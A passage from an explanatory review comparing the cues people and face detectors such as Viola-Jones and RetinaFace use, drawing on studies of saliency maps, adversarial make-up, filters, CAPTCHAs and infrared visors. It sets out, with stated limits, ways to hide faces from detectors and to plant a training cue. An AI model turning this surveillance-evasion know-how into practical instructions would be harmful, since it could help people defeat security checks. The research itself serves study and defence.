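Each feature in Viola-Jones refers to particular rectangles, but a weight in the middle of RetinaFace multiplies a value that already depends on many pixels and earlier weights, and the result feeds into calculations for both faces and background. The largest version has 262 megabytes of weights, and no single weight represents a cue such as "dark eyes". The training labels don't identify the cues either, since they only record where the faces are, not which properties make them recognisable.

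### Inferring cues by covering parts of a picture

The simplest way to test whether a detector depends on part of a face is to cover that part and run the detector again. In *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection*, Iqbal, Shekar and Mishra (2023) blackened the lower half of every face in the WIDER FACE validation set, then ran RetinaFace and six other neural networks on the pictures. They did not train the networks on blackened faces, so the networks could not have learned to treat a black rectangle as a sign of a face. But because they covered only the lower half, the test can't show whether the eyes matter more than the mouth.

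If a face contains several sufficient cues, covering one may not change the detector's score, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the detector doesn't use that cue. If the score does fall, the cause may be the missing part or the unfamiliar black shape in its place.

A saliency map extends the idea to the whole picture. It is a heat map that estimates how much each region contributed to a detection. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues made such maps with a method called D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). For most of their maps, they generated 5,000 random masks, each hiding about half of the picture, and ran the detector on every masked version. They scored each mask by how well the original detection survived, multiplying the overlap between the old and new boxes, the similarity of the category probabilities, and the detector's confidence that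 the box contained any object. Values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, for example, would give a score of 0.36. Adding up the masks, weighted by their scores, gives high values to regions that tended to be visible when the detection survived.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied D-RISE to detectors for everyday objects. The saliency map for a sink often included the tap above it, outside the sink's bounding box, and the average map for a person emphasised the upper body. In one picture, the detector missed a backpack, but the map showed that the straps still counted as evidence for one. A missed object can therefore contain some of the detector's cues, so these maps are useful for studying whether a detector finds no evidence or too little in a human-only face.

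The maps are approximate. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that random masking results depend on the number of masks and how the program generates them. A map also shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that area matters. If the eyes of a portrait light up on the map, the detector may depend on their darkness, their shape, the texture of the eyelashes or their distance from the nose.

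Faster methods use the network's weights to make the map, much as an attacker uses them to make an adversarial example. Petsiuk and colleagues tried two such methods on a detector called YOLOv3, but the maps could not isolate the reasons for a single detection. One method highlighted every object of a similar category in the picture. They also cite earlier work in which some widely used maps hardly changed after researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Such maps may look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but they can't be showing what the network learned. D-RISE passed this check because its maps became unintelligible when the weights were random.

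### Inferring cues by changing the training set

Covering parts of a picture tests a detector that has already been trained. Researchers can also change the training pictures and measure what the detector then detects, which they could hardly do with people. To plant a cue, Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at one corner of the object's box in every training picture of a fire hydrant or stop sign, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered pictures. On ordinary pictures without dots, its average precision was 11 percent lower for hydrants and 13 percent lower for stop signs than with normal training. When they placed a dot on empty background, the detector could report a hydrant there, and D-RISE correctly identified the dot as the reason.

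This shows that a detector can learn a cue unrelated to the object because the two appeared together in training. Face detectors may not have learned such a cue, since real photographs rarely contain anything as regular as these dots.

Hamilton and colleagues changed the training set to find out what RetinaFace would need to detect face-like objects. Fine-tuning it mainly on animal faces raised its average precision on these objects to 16.7 percent, compared with 9.8 percent for the human-face control. Training on a wider variety of faces therefore helped, even though the added faces belonged to real animals. It is less clear which cue was responsible, because animal faces differ from human ones in colour, fur, shape and proportions all at once. All such experiments are also limited because fine-tuning changes the network, which may then depend on cues that the original did not use.

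### Texture, context and landmarks

Texture means the fine surface pattern of an image, such as skin, fur or wood grain. A detector that required skin-like texture would reject most face-like objects, even those whose layout closely matched a face. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues fine-tuned RetinaFace on photographs processed with a Sobel filter, which replaces an image with a map of how sharply the brightness changes at each point. The filter preserves strong outlines, and training on filtered images reduces a network's dependence on texture. This training improved detection of face-like objects only slightly, as did adding motion blur, random noise or fog.

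The small effect suggests that texture isn't the main obstacle, but Hamilton and colleagues may have removed a useful cue along with the texture. A Sobel filter usually keeps the strength of a change in brightness and discards its direction, so dark eyes on a light face can look the same as light eyes on a dark one.

The evidence for context, meaning whatever surrounds the face, is stronger. Deng and colleagues graded about 199,000 WIDER FACE faces by how easily a person could mark the landmarks. They put 94,095 of them, or 47 percent, in a category that people could distinguish only by context. A network trained on such faces can benefit from using shoulders, hair and neighbouring people as evidence, and RetinaFace includes layers designed to use information from a wider area.

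In *Finding Tiny Faces*, Hu and Ramanan (2016) measured how much a face's surroundings help a detector. They compared a network that received only the area of the face with networks that also received the surroundings, training each to find faces of one fixed size. The best amount of surrounding context improved accuracy by 18.9 percent for faces of 25 by 20 pixels, but by only 1.5 percent for faces of 250 by 200 pixels. Too much context made results on tiny faces worse because the network began to fit accidental details of the training pictures.

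Like detectors, people seem to turn to context when the face itself contains too little detail. Hu and Ramanan asked people to judge which of a detector's reports were real faces, and showing a window of 300 pixels around each small face reduced their errors by 20 percent. With large faces, people hardly needed the surroundings. All the non-faces in this test were patterns that the detector had mistaken for faces, so people might need less context to reject ordinary background.

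The role of landmarks is harder to assess. Adding the landmark task to RetinaFace's training raised its average precision on the hard WIDER FACE validation faces from 91.3 to 91.7 percent. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that locating landmarks is crucial for accurate detection. But the gain is small, and they report a single result for each setting, without showing how much results vary between training runs. RetinaFace also calculates the landmarks and the face score side by side from the same information, rather than first finding two eyes and then using them to detect a face. It could therefore, in principle, give a blank oval a high face score along with positions for five landmarks that the oval doesn't have.

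The size of a face in a picture also affects detection. Hu and Ramanan found that doubling a picture's size and using a network trained for medium faces raised performance on small faces from 69 to 75 percent, even though enlarging a picture adds no information about the face. They suspect this is because the network was first trained on ImageNet, a general image collection in which most objects were of medium size. Training on pictures of other things can therefore affect which sizes of face a network detects best.

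### Detectors in current use

Researchers who study face-like objects still use RetinaFace, including Hamilton and colleagues in 2024 and Chen and colleagues in 2026. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) describes WIDER FACE as the de facto benchmark for face detection. Neither fact shows which detectors phones, cameras and online services were running in 2025 and 2026. Iqbal and colleagues included two small networks, EXTD and LFFD, because they can run on devices with little computing power, and considered them the most likely to spread. Outsiders may have access only to a proprietary detector's inputs and outputs, which is one reason Petsiuk and colleagues designed D-RISE to work without the weights.

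RetinaFace comes in several versions, each built on a different network. Hamilton and colleagues' figure of 7.9 percent came from a version built on a small network called MobileNet. A version built on the larger ResNet50 scored only 2.8 percent. A finding about one version may not hold for another, and is even less likely to hold for a detector with a different design.

### Comparison with the human cues

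| Cue | People | Viola-Jones | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes darker than the cheeks | Strong cue | First feature that training selected | Effect not isolated |
| Layout | Upright layout speeds detection | Features have fixed places, so tilted faces often fail | Training includes five landmarks, but their effect on the face score is unclear |
| Colour | Minor role at most | None | Available, but training varies colours at random |
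| Texture | Not necessary, as face-like objects show | Mostly coarse differences in brightness | Reducing it in training helped only slightly with face-like objects |
| Surroundings | Help with small faces | Only what fits inside the window | Part of the design, and probably most useful for small faces |

The entry for dark eyes under RetinaFace reflects a lack of testing. The contrast is so common in photographs of faces that a network trained on WIDER FACE probably makes some use of it. Researchers could measure how much by running RetinaFace on full negatives and on Gilad and colleagues' negatives with positive eyes. If the score fell sharply for a full negative and recovered when the eyes were made positive, RetinaFace would be using the cue, as people and Viola-Jones do.

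## What an attacker has to model

Someone who wants a detector to miss a face, or to report one that isn't there, usually has to consider how people will react too. Face paint that hides a person from a camera may attract a guard's attention, and a pattern that a detector classifies as a face is less useful if passers-by wonder what it is. The attacker has to predict how both the detector and people will respond, but can test only the detector thousands of times on a computer.

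### The two-observer problem

Call the original picture or scene x, and let A(x) stand for every version of it that the attacker could produce by wearing, printing or editing something. The attacker looks for a version x′ such that

x′ is in A(x), D(x′) = d and H(x′) = h

Here D is the detector's verdict and H is the human's, while d and h are the verdicts the attacker wants. For someone hiding a real face, d is "no face". For McCoyd and Wagner's granite picture, d was "face" and h was "no face".

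The contents of A(x) depend on the situation. Someone editing a photograph before posting it can change every pixel separately, but a person walking past a camera can change only their own appearance, not the angle or the light.

An attacker can calculate D, or at least try out pictures on a similar program. Nobody has a formula for H, so most attacks replace it with a limit on how much the picture may change. To hide a face, the attacker then solves an easier problem:

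make the face score of x′ as low as possible, while distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed. If it is small enough that people can't tell the altered picture x′ from the original x, they will judge both the same way. But the limit also rules out many pictures that would have worked just as well for the attacker. For example, halving the light in a photograph changes nearly every pixel, but people still see the face.

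### Three questions for people

A person can judge at least three things: whether there is a face, whose face it is, and whether anything looks odd. These judgements can vary independently. A man in clown make-up plainly has a face, though his friends may not recognise him, and he looks out of place at an airport but not at a circus. Which of these judgements matter depends on the attack.

| Alteration | Wanted from the program | Is there a face? | Whose face is it? | Does anything look odd? |
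|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold face paint, as in the CV Dazzle designs | No face detected | People will still see one | Matters only if someone is looking for the wearer | Yes, so the wearer needs a setting where this doesn't matter |
| Natural make-up | Face detected but not identified | Must be yes | Matters if a guard has a photograph | Must be no |
| Printed pattern disguised as decoration | Face detected where there is none | Must be no | Does not arise | Must be no |

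The wearer of bold paint hardly needs a model of human vision, because people will see both the face and the paint. Someone using natural make-up has to predict accurately what will look normal on a particular person. To design the printed pattern, the attacker has to know which cues make people see a face, so that they can leave out or hide those cues while keeping the ones the detector uses.

Most earlier attacks that worked in front of a camera used printed patterns on glasses, hats or stickers. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) object that these look suspicious and that officials often ask people to take off hats and glasses before an identity check.

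### Stand-ins for human judgement

The simplest stand-in for a human observer is pixel distance. The most common version, called the ℓ2 norm, squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the total. The maximum norm is the largest change in any one pixel. Here are two hypothetical changes to a grey photograph of a face, 160 pixels wide and 160 high:

| Change | Pixels changed | Change in each | ℓ2 norm | Maximum norm |
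|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture becomes slightly brighter | 25,600 | 10 | √(25,600 × 10²) = 1,600 | 10 |
| A dark square appears on one cheek | 100 | 100 | √(100 × 100²) = 1,000 | 100 |

Most people would notice the square at once and miss the brightening, yet the square has the smaller ℓ2 norm. The maximum norm correctly ranks the square as the larger change, but it gives the even brightening the same value, 10, as stripes that are alternately 10 levels lighter and 10 levels darker, which are much easier to see on smooth skin.

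Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the two pictures one small window at a time. For each window it multiplies three numbers, which measure how well the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark agree. Each number is 1 for a perfect match. If the average brightness rises from 120 to 130, the brightness term is roughly

(2 × 120 × 130) ÷ (120² + 130²) = 31,200 ÷ 31,300 ≈ 0.997

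Brightening the picture evenly leaves the other two terms at 1, so the similarity stays at 0.997. The dark square changes the pattern, and similarity drops sharply in any window that touches it. But with windows 11 pixels wide, only about 400 of the 25,600 touch it. Even if similarity fell to zero in all of those, the average for the picture would still be about 0.98. SSIM correctly gives the square the lower score, since it is the bigger change, but the square would still pass a minimum of 0.95. Attack papers often report structural dissimilarity instead, usually (1 − SSIM) ÷ 2, which rises as the pictures grow less alike.

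To compute a learned perceptual distance, researchers run two pictures through a neural network and compare the values in its inner layers. They can weight these values to fit people's judgements of which of two altered pictures looks closer to an original. This makes the distance less sensitive to changes that people ignore, such as a shift of one pixel. However, this substitute for human judgement relies on a neural network, so an attacker might find alterations that produce a small distance but are obvious to people.

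All three measures compare a picture with its original. They don't show whether the result contains a face, and they don't account for the setting. For example, ordinary lipstick visibly changes a photograph without looking odd.

Experiments on pictures in general show that large pixel changes can look realistic and small ones can be visible. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that change a picture's colours or texture without keeping the pixel changes small. Online workers saw each altered picture beside its original for three seconds and chose the realistic one. They picked the recoloured version 47.6 percent of the time and the retextured version 43.3 percent, where 50 percent would mean they couldn't tell the difference. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that attacks often described as imperceptible leave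 visible marks when they have to work reliably against networks that resist them.

### How visible attacks on face recognition are

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, compared these measures with human judgements of faces. A black-box attack uses a program's outputs but not its weights. Their target was a recognition program, which turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close enough. Four attacks altered one photograph in each of 500 matching pairs until the program no longer accepted the match. A separate program had already found and cropped the faces, so the study did not test detection.

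To measure the human side, Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues showed paid online workers an ordinary face and a heavily altered one as examples. Each worker then judged ten pictures as digitally altered, not altered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers saw each picture, and the majority answer counted. These are four of the results:

| Attack and limit (ε) | ℓ2 norm | Structural dissimilarity | Pictures judged correctly |
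|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 25 | 6.57 | 0.031 | 68% |
| Bandits, 20 | 6.75 | 0.033 | 54% |
| Square, 12 | 8.49 | 0.033 | 71% |
| Square, 14 | 10.02 | 0.047 | 60% |

Bandits changed the pictures slightly more than NES by both measures, but workers judged fewer of the Bandits pictures correctly. Bandits and the weaker setting of Square had the same structural dissimilarity, but the percentage of pictures judged correctly differed by 17 points. Each percentage seems to rest on only 100 pictures, so the 8-point gap between NES and the stronger setting of Square could easily be chance. The larger gaps are better evidence, but they are also the most striking in a table of 24 results, so chance may have inflated them. The two distance measures rose and fell almost together, so reporting both adds little. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues did not test a learned perceptual distance.

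No tested attack achieved complete success while escaping human notice, but Bandits came close. At its strongest setting it succeeded on 99.8 percent of the pairs, and workers judged 54 percent of its pictures correctly, which is close to guessing. NES reached 100 percent success at the setting in the table, but workers judged about 68 percent of its pictures correctly.

The human accuracy figure is hard to interpret because it combines altered and unaltered pictures. A worker who called everything unaltered would get all the ordinary photographs right and miss every attack. Workers could also answer "impossible to tell," so guessing need not produce exactly 50 percent, and for one setting the figure was only 42 percent. These workers had seen an example and were looking for alterations, so they probably noticed more than someone scrolling past the same photograph online would. They seemed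 to notice attacks most often on faces with a lot of bright, visible skin.

Other user studies measured different things, so their numbers aren't comparable. *Face-Off* (2020) measured how much alteration people would tolerate, and people can notice a change and still accept it. In that study, 167 workers rated portraits and 163 rated pictures in which the face was only part of the scene. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), respondents saw examples of several attacks, read how well they worked, and ranked them. They considered the most visible attacks, including patches and colour changes, the most harmful, and the least visible ones the least harmful. The survey only measured opinion, but it suggests that attackers may have to weaken their attacks to keep them inconspicuous.

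*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) provides a more recent comparison. Its attacks alter a photograph to disrupt face-swapping software, which puts one person's face into a picture of another. Participants saw each picture for two seconds and scored its visible flaws from 1 to 5. Each person rated 25 originals and 25 pictures from each of three attacks, and the attack the paper proposes was less noticeable than the other two. The ratings of the originals provide a baseline for these scores. However, a person who suspects an alteration can look for longer than two seconds.

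### Natural make-up

Guetta and colleagues tested whether ordinary-looking make-up could stop a face recognition program from identifying someone. They used one program to find the regions of each volunteer's face that most affected its decision, and added digital make-up there until the program no longer recognised the person. A make-up artist then copied the design onto the volunteer's face. Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked along a corridor past two cameras connected to a different recognition program.

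On average, this program identified the volunteers in 47.57 percent of frames when they wore no make-up, 33.73 percent when they wore randomly chosen make-up, and 1.22 percent when they wore the designed make-up. The random make-up was on average slightly more intense than the designed make-up, so placement probably mattered more than amount. Recognition was unreliable even for bare faces, ranging from 21 to 74 percent of frames depending on the volunteer.

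Guetta and colleagues calculated these rates as

frames with the person identified ÷ frames with a face detected

Frames in which the detector missed the face don't count either way, so the figures can't show whether the make-up made detection harder. An attacker who wants to look like an unknown member of the public needs the detector to find their face. A guard might find it odd if the system detected no face on somebody they could see walking.

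This experiment provides much weaker evidence about people, because Guetta and colleagues did not ask any observers whether the make-up looked natural. Instead, they limited the designs to conventional techniques, such as eyeshadow, lipstick, blush and contouring, in everyday colours and without drawn shapes. To check the added make-up's intensity, they calculated how colourful it was in the digital pictures. The average was 2.64 for the designed make-up and 2.85 for the random make-up.

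Colourfulness is a poor measure of how odd make-up looks. Brown contouring in an unusual place may add little colour and still look strange, and a design that nobody would notice on one person may stand out on another. The score also describes the digital design, but a guard would see the make-up artist's copy on a moving face. No one tested whether a guard with a photograph could still identify the volunteers. The experiment provides good evidence about one recognition program, but its assumption about people is untested.

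### CAPTCHAs based on faces

CAPTCHAs are online security tests that people should pass and automated programs should fail. Some of their designers have tried to solve the two-observer problem with the opposite aim. If people can find faces that detectors miss, a website can ask visitors to point them out.

Rui and Liu proposed a test of this kind in *Artifacial* (2003). *ARTiFACIAL* (Rui and Liu, 2004) lists four conditions that face detectors of the time handled badly: tilted heads, asymmetrical features, unusual light and shade, and backgrounds containing face-like clutter. Their program combined all four by rotating a computer model of a head, moving the eyes, eyebrows and mouth corners slightly out of place, changing the brightness of parts of the picture, and scattering copies of facial features around the complete face. Visitors had to find the complete face and click on the corners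 of its eyes and mouth.

Thirty-four people each looked for the face in ten pictures and found it in 339 of the 340 trials, taking 14 seconds on average. Three detectors, one of them similar to Viola-Jones, found 1, 3 and 0 faces in 1,000 pictures. The first detector's one success was doubtful, because it seemed to have mistaken two dark areas above the face for the eyes. When Rui and Liu gave another program the face's location, it located all six points in 0.2 percent of pictures. Multiplying this by the best detector's 0.3 percent gives an estimated success rate of 0.0006 percent for an automated attack.

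Li (2015), in *A computer vision attack on the ARTiFACIAL CAPTCHA*, wrote a program for these pictures instead of using general detectors. It passed 18 percent of 800 tests, taking about a second and a half per test. Researchers often consider a CAPTCHA broken if programs can solve 1 percent, since a program can keep trying. Rui and Liu had measured how three existing detectors failed, but those failures were a poor guide to how well a program designed for the task could do.

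*FaceDCAPTCHA* (2013), one of several face-based tests by Goswami and colleagues, required people to select distorted human faces from a complex background without choosing any that weren't human. *FR-CAPTCHA*, by Goswami, Powell and colleagues (2014), added recognition: people had to click on two pictures of the same person. The researchers explicitly designed it for two observers, searching for the distortion settings that gave the most correct answers from people and the fewest from programs. Unlike most attackers, they could use real people for the search. In 1,794 answers from 220 volunteers, people coped well with rotation but scored only 79 percent when the faces blended strongly into the background.

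With the final settings, people passed 98 percent of 30,000 tests in one session and 85 percent of 12,000 in another. The designers also added emoticons, which they expected detectors to confuse with human faces. People can easily see that an emoticon has a face without mistaking it for a person.

The evidence that programs failed is less convincing. Goswami and colleagues report that neither Viola-Jones nor a commercial system found every face in any of the test pictures, but a program needs to find only two matching faces to solve the test. The related *fgCAPTCHA* reports that people had a very high success rate in 40,000 tests and that three well-known detectors had no successes. All these detectors predate RetinaFace and similar networks, which do far better on difficult photographs.

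A test can also fail because programs find a cue that its designers overlooked. In *Avatar CAPTCHA*, D'Souza, Polina and Yampolskiy (2012) asked people to pick out the computer-generated faces in a set of 12 greyscale pictures. People succeeded 62 percent of the time, while random guessing would succeed once in 4,096 attempts. In *Solving Avatar Captchas Automatically*, Korayem, Mohamed and colleagues tried standard machine-learning methods, and their program did as well as people. They attribute much of its success to biases in the picture collections, which would let a program separate real faces from computer-generated ones without learning what makes a face look human.

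## Real faces that people see and detectors miss

CAPTCHA designers looked for faces that people could find but programs could not. Anyone who wants to stay visible to friends and hidden from a camera's software has a similar aim, but has to use their own face.

### Make-up that reverses light and dark

*CV Dazzle* is a set of hairstyles and make-up designed to stop the Viola-Jones detector from finding a face. The artist Adam Harvey began it in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. He named it after the "dazzle" patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War to disguise their size and direction. Like those ships, Harvey's models remain visible to people.

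Harvey used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and varies its most successful candidates, to generate the faces that best suited the Viola-Jones detector. They were symmetrical, with dark areas around the eyes and under the nose and a consistent pattern at the nose bridge. The looks reverse some of these relations. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, an early account of the project, calls the ideal result an "anti-face", in which normally light areas, such as the nose bridge and upper cheeks, become dark. Those two areas are the light sides of the first two contrasts that training selected for Viola-Jones. The beard area mattered less because it varies so much between people.

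People can still see the wearer's face because most of the cues they use are still there, as with the painted cheeks in the earlier Viola-Jones example. Harvey ran no experiment with people, but nobody is likely to overlook the face in his photographs. Recognising who the wearer is may be harder. *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Buttle and East in which traditional spiral tattoos made people much worse at recognising faces.

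Harvey's table lists results for five looks against four versions of Viola-Jones from OpenCV, a free software library. The detectors missed the face in 19 of the 20 tests, but one of the four versions detects faces in profile, so its failures on frontal portraits are weak evidence that the looks work. The table also has no results for the same people without make-up. Each look appears in a single portrait with passport-style pose and lighting, and Harvey warns that light from above would move the shadows and change the outcome.

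He also states that the first five looks are out of date. They targeted only Viola-Jones, which he thinks security systems abandoned between 2013 and 2016, and he has advised against using the looks since 2016. In 2020 he designed two more looks for neural networks, which he says work by breaking up the geometric relations between facial features. His results table covers only the first five looks. If the newer looks do disrupt those relations, they interfere with a cue that people also use, so whether people still see a face in them would need a separate test.

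### Faces with most of their area covered

Harvey's looks show that people and a detector can disagree about a face. In *Perceptual Annotation*, Scheirer, Anthony and colleagues (2014) measured how much of a face each needs, using an online test called "Face in the Branches". On each of 102 trials, a volunteer saw three pictures side by side for 0.45 or 0.9 seconds and chose the one that contained a face. Only 10 to 30 percent of the face was left uncovered. The researchers also ran two detectors, Google's Picasa and Face.com, on the same kinds of picture. All the faces were frontal, and Picasa had detected each one before it was covered, so a later failure was due to the covering or the new background.

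People guessing at random would be right a third of the time, whereas a detector gets no such help. Scheirer and colleagues therefore rescaled the human results so that guessing counts as zero:

corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

A person who chose correctly on 73 percent of trials would score about 60 percent. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, read the curves as showing that people reached 60 percent accuracy with about 25 percent of the face visible, while Picasa needed about 60 percent of the face to be visible. Scheirer and colleagues report that people were nearly perfect with 40 percent visible when the background was random noise. That level is outside the range they say they showed people, so the result probably comes from extending the fitted curve. At visibility levels where people were nearly perfect,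 both detectors found almost nothing.

The correction removes lucky guesses, but people still had an easier task. They knew that one picture in each set of three contained a face, so they could choose the most likely one even if none looked convincing. Picasa assessed each picture separately and detected a face only if the evidence passed a fixed threshold. Some of the gap may come from this difference in task rather than from a difference in cues. People also did significantly worse when the background was a texture that imitated the fine structure of faces with the features scrambled, so they seem to have found some of the faces by noticing that a patch differed from its surroundings.

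Picasa also missed many faces that weren't artificially covered. In a second test, Scheirer and colleagues ran it on a collection of 25,993 faces in ordinary photographs, in which people had marked the features. It missed 10,496, or 40 percent.

### Filters that hurt machines and filters that hurt people

Wilber and colleagues tested Facebook's detector, which in 2016 ran automatically on uploaded photographs. They applied filters at different strengths to 100 photographs of celebrities and uploaded more than 19,000 pictures to test accounts. The detector returned boxes but apparently no confidence scores. They counted a box as correct if its overlap score with the marked face was above 0.1. They chose this lenient threshold because the marked boxes were much tighter than Facebook's. On the unfiltered photographs, the detector seemed to miss three faces, but two of those were marked incorrectly.

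The table gives the approximate share of faces detected at each filter's strongest setting and the researchers' rating of how badly the filter damaged the picture.

| Filter | Faces detected | Damage to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22% | Low |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 17% | Low |
| Blur around the eyes | 30% | Low |
| Blur | 37% | Medium |
| Black bar over the eyes | 21% | Medium |
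| White bar over the eyes | 2% | Medium |
| Swirl | 34% | High |
| Black "leopard spots" | 1% | High |
| Rotation | 1% | High |
| Warp | 1% | High |
| Darkening | 94% | High |

Most filters eventually made faces hard to find for both people and Facebook's detector. Wilber and colleagues call noise, bars over the eyes and leopard spots "machine-hurting" because the detector missed faces that people could still see. They call darkening "human-hurting" because the detector still found faces in pictures that looked almost black.

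The paper's text puts detection at under 20 percent, slightly lower than the table does. At its strongest setting, the noise filter changed each pixel's brightness by a random amount, typically about 50 levels out of 255. Averaging over many pixels removes most of this noise. In the earlier Viola-Jones example, the average brightness of the 64-pixel eye band would typically be wrong by only 50 ÷ √64 = 6.25 levels, far less than the 60-level difference between the eyes and cheeks. The coarse pattern of a face therefore survives, which helps explain why people can still see it. Facebook's detector probably needed finer detail, or the noise disrupted some other step, such as a correction for contrast.

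White bars hid more faces than black ones because they reversed the usual contrast between the eyes and the cheeks. In the same example, where the cheeks have a brightness of 140, a black bar makes the eye band up to 140 levels darker than the cheeks, which preserves the usual order, while a white bar makes it up to 115 levels lighter. Wilber and colleagues similarly explain that a white bar removes the dark shadows around the eyes, which detectors use as a cue. Both figures come from the same 100 photographs, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 2 percent and 21 percent.

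But Facebook's detector also missed most of the faces with the black bar, so a dark band above lighter cheeks was not enough for detection. The bar removes all detail from the eyes and covers the bridge of the nose, so the eyes no longer stand out as two dark areas with a lighter one between them. Either loss could explain the missed detections.

Darkening leaves both contrasts in the file. If the eyes have a value of 4 and the cheeks a value of 7, a person sees two shades of black, but a program can multiply every value by 20 and recover 80 and 140. Wilber and colleagues note that programs commonly correct contrast this way. A person with an image editor could do the same, so this result depends more on how much of the file people can see on a screen than on their idea of a face.

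When leopard spots covered a face, detection depended on the size of the gaps as well as the visible area. Small, sharp spots covering 40 percent of each face hid almost all the faces from Facebook's face detector, but larger or blurred spots left most of them detectable. A single "percent visible" figure, like those from Face in the Branches, therefore can't describe how much evidence of a face remains.

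### The missing human half of the Facebook study

The distinction between filters that hinder machines and filters that hinder people depends on what people can see, but Wilber and colleagues did not test any participants. They describe their damage ratings as subjective, and like McCoyd and Wagner, they knew that every picture contained a face.

The ratings also don't measure whether people can detect a face. Rotation gets a "high" rating, although people can easily see a face in a rotated photograph. Leopard spots also get a "high" rating, yet the text describes the faces behind them as reasonably easy to see. An experiment with people would need pictures with and without faces, filtered at the same strengths as the pictures given to Facebook. The viewers would need to be people who had not seen the originals.

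Some of the conclusions are safe without such an experiment. Few people would fail to see a face with a white bar over its eyes. The comparison between white and black bars concerns only the detector, so the weak human evidence doesn't affect it. The noise result is less certain, because nobody measured how many faces people would miss at the strongest setting.

### Scarves, sunglasses and covered noses

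Wilber and colleagues also ran Facebook's detector on existing collections of photographs in which people wore ordinary things over their faces.

| Collection | What covers the face | Photographs | Faces detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARFace | Nothing | 417 | 99.5% |
| ARFace | Sunglasses | 417 | 96.4% |
| ARFace | Scarf | 417 | 88.0% |
| UMB-DB | Nothing | 883 | 99.8% |
| UMB-DB | Hat | 183 | 94.5% |
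| UMB-DB | Hair | 33 | 90.9% |
| UMB-DB | Scarf | 151 | 57.0% |

Scarves hid the most faces from detection, but the results differed greatly between the two collections. The scarves in ARFace cover the mouth and usually leave the nose visible, while those in UMB-DB typically cover the nose too. People in the UMB-DB scarf pictures also tend to have their eyes closed. Wilber and colleagues suggest both differences as explanations, but their effects can't be distinguished using these photographs.

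The nose also seems to matter in a third collection, which has 1,345 faces with labels for each hidden feature. Facebook found 97.8 percent of these faces overall, but only 61.9 percent of those with the tip of the nose covered. The lower figure must come from fewer than 80 faces, since Facebook missed only 30 in the whole collection. An object over the tip of the nose usually hides much else too, so the nose itself may not be the important cue.

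Covering the mouth reduced detection more than covering the eyes did, which seems to conflict with the success of the white bars. The colour of the covering may partly explain this. Sunglasses are usually dark, so they keep the eye region darker than the cheeks, and the detectors' training images probably included many people in sunglasses. A white bar reverses the contrast and is rare in ordinary photographs.

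### Different sensors or different cues

A detector can also miss a face because the camera records something that people cannot see. *Privacy Visor* (Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen, 2013) describes goggles fitted with 11 small near-infrared lamps. People see wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, whereas the sensors in digital cameras respond to wavelengths from about 200 to 1,100 nanometres. The lamps were brightest at 870 nanometres, so the camera recorded glare around the eyes and nose while someone facing the wearer saw only goggles.

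Ten people posed at distances of 1 to 20 metres, facing the camera or turned by 10 or 20 degrees. With the lamps on their goggles lit, Viola-Jones detected nobody at any distance or angle. With the lamps off, it detected all ten from the front at every distance below 16 metres, just as it did without the goggles. The light, rather than the plastic frame, therefore prevented detection.

A person in the room and the detector receive different light through different sensors, so their disagreement isn't evidence of which cues either one uses. Someone who looks at the photograph afterwards sees the glare too, and has the same pixels as the detector. If that viewer still sees a face, the disagreement comes from how the two use the evidence. Yamada and colleagues placed the lamps to brighten areas that Viola-Jones expects to be dark, so they were exploiting one of the detector's cues as well as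 its sensor. They did not ask people to judge the photographs, though, so they measured only the detector's response to those pixels.

Tripwire's *privacy visor designed to interfere with facial recognition technology* reports that the earlier visor worked only on cameras affected by infrared light. A later version instead used an angled sheet of white plastic to reflect ordinary light towards the camera, which made the eye region bright, according to CIO's *How Japan's Privacy Visor fools face-recognition cameras*. People and cameras both register ordinary light, so if a person sees a face that the system misses, the difference must come from how each processes that light.

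By 2016, neither Harvey's method nor the infrared visor reliably hid faces from Facebook. Wilber and colleagues show one example of each in which Facebook detected the face, though they add that it sometimes failed to do so. They give no rates, so we can't tell from these examples how much protection remained.

### What newer detectors still miss

Ordinary face masks no longer hinder detection much, at least in good conditions. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reprints results from an earlier study in which eight people stood against a white wall in a bright room. When these people wore masks, RetinaFace and another neural network, MTCNN, found the real face in every picture. The older detector dlib found it in 92 percent, but with an average confidence of 0.17, compared with 0.60 for bare faces. These pictures are easier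 than Facebook's scarf photographs in other ways, so better detectors can't account for all of the improvement.

When people covered their faces with their hands, dlib detected 0.5 percent of the faces, MTCNN 10 percent and RetinaFace 12 percent. Whether these misses are failures depends on whether people see a face in the same images, which the study did not measure. A viewer knows that someone is there but may see very little of a face.

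Masks still make faces harder to identify. In *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (2026), a general recognition program correctly judged 81 percent of 100,000 pairs of masked-face pictures, and the best version adapted to masks reached 90 percent.

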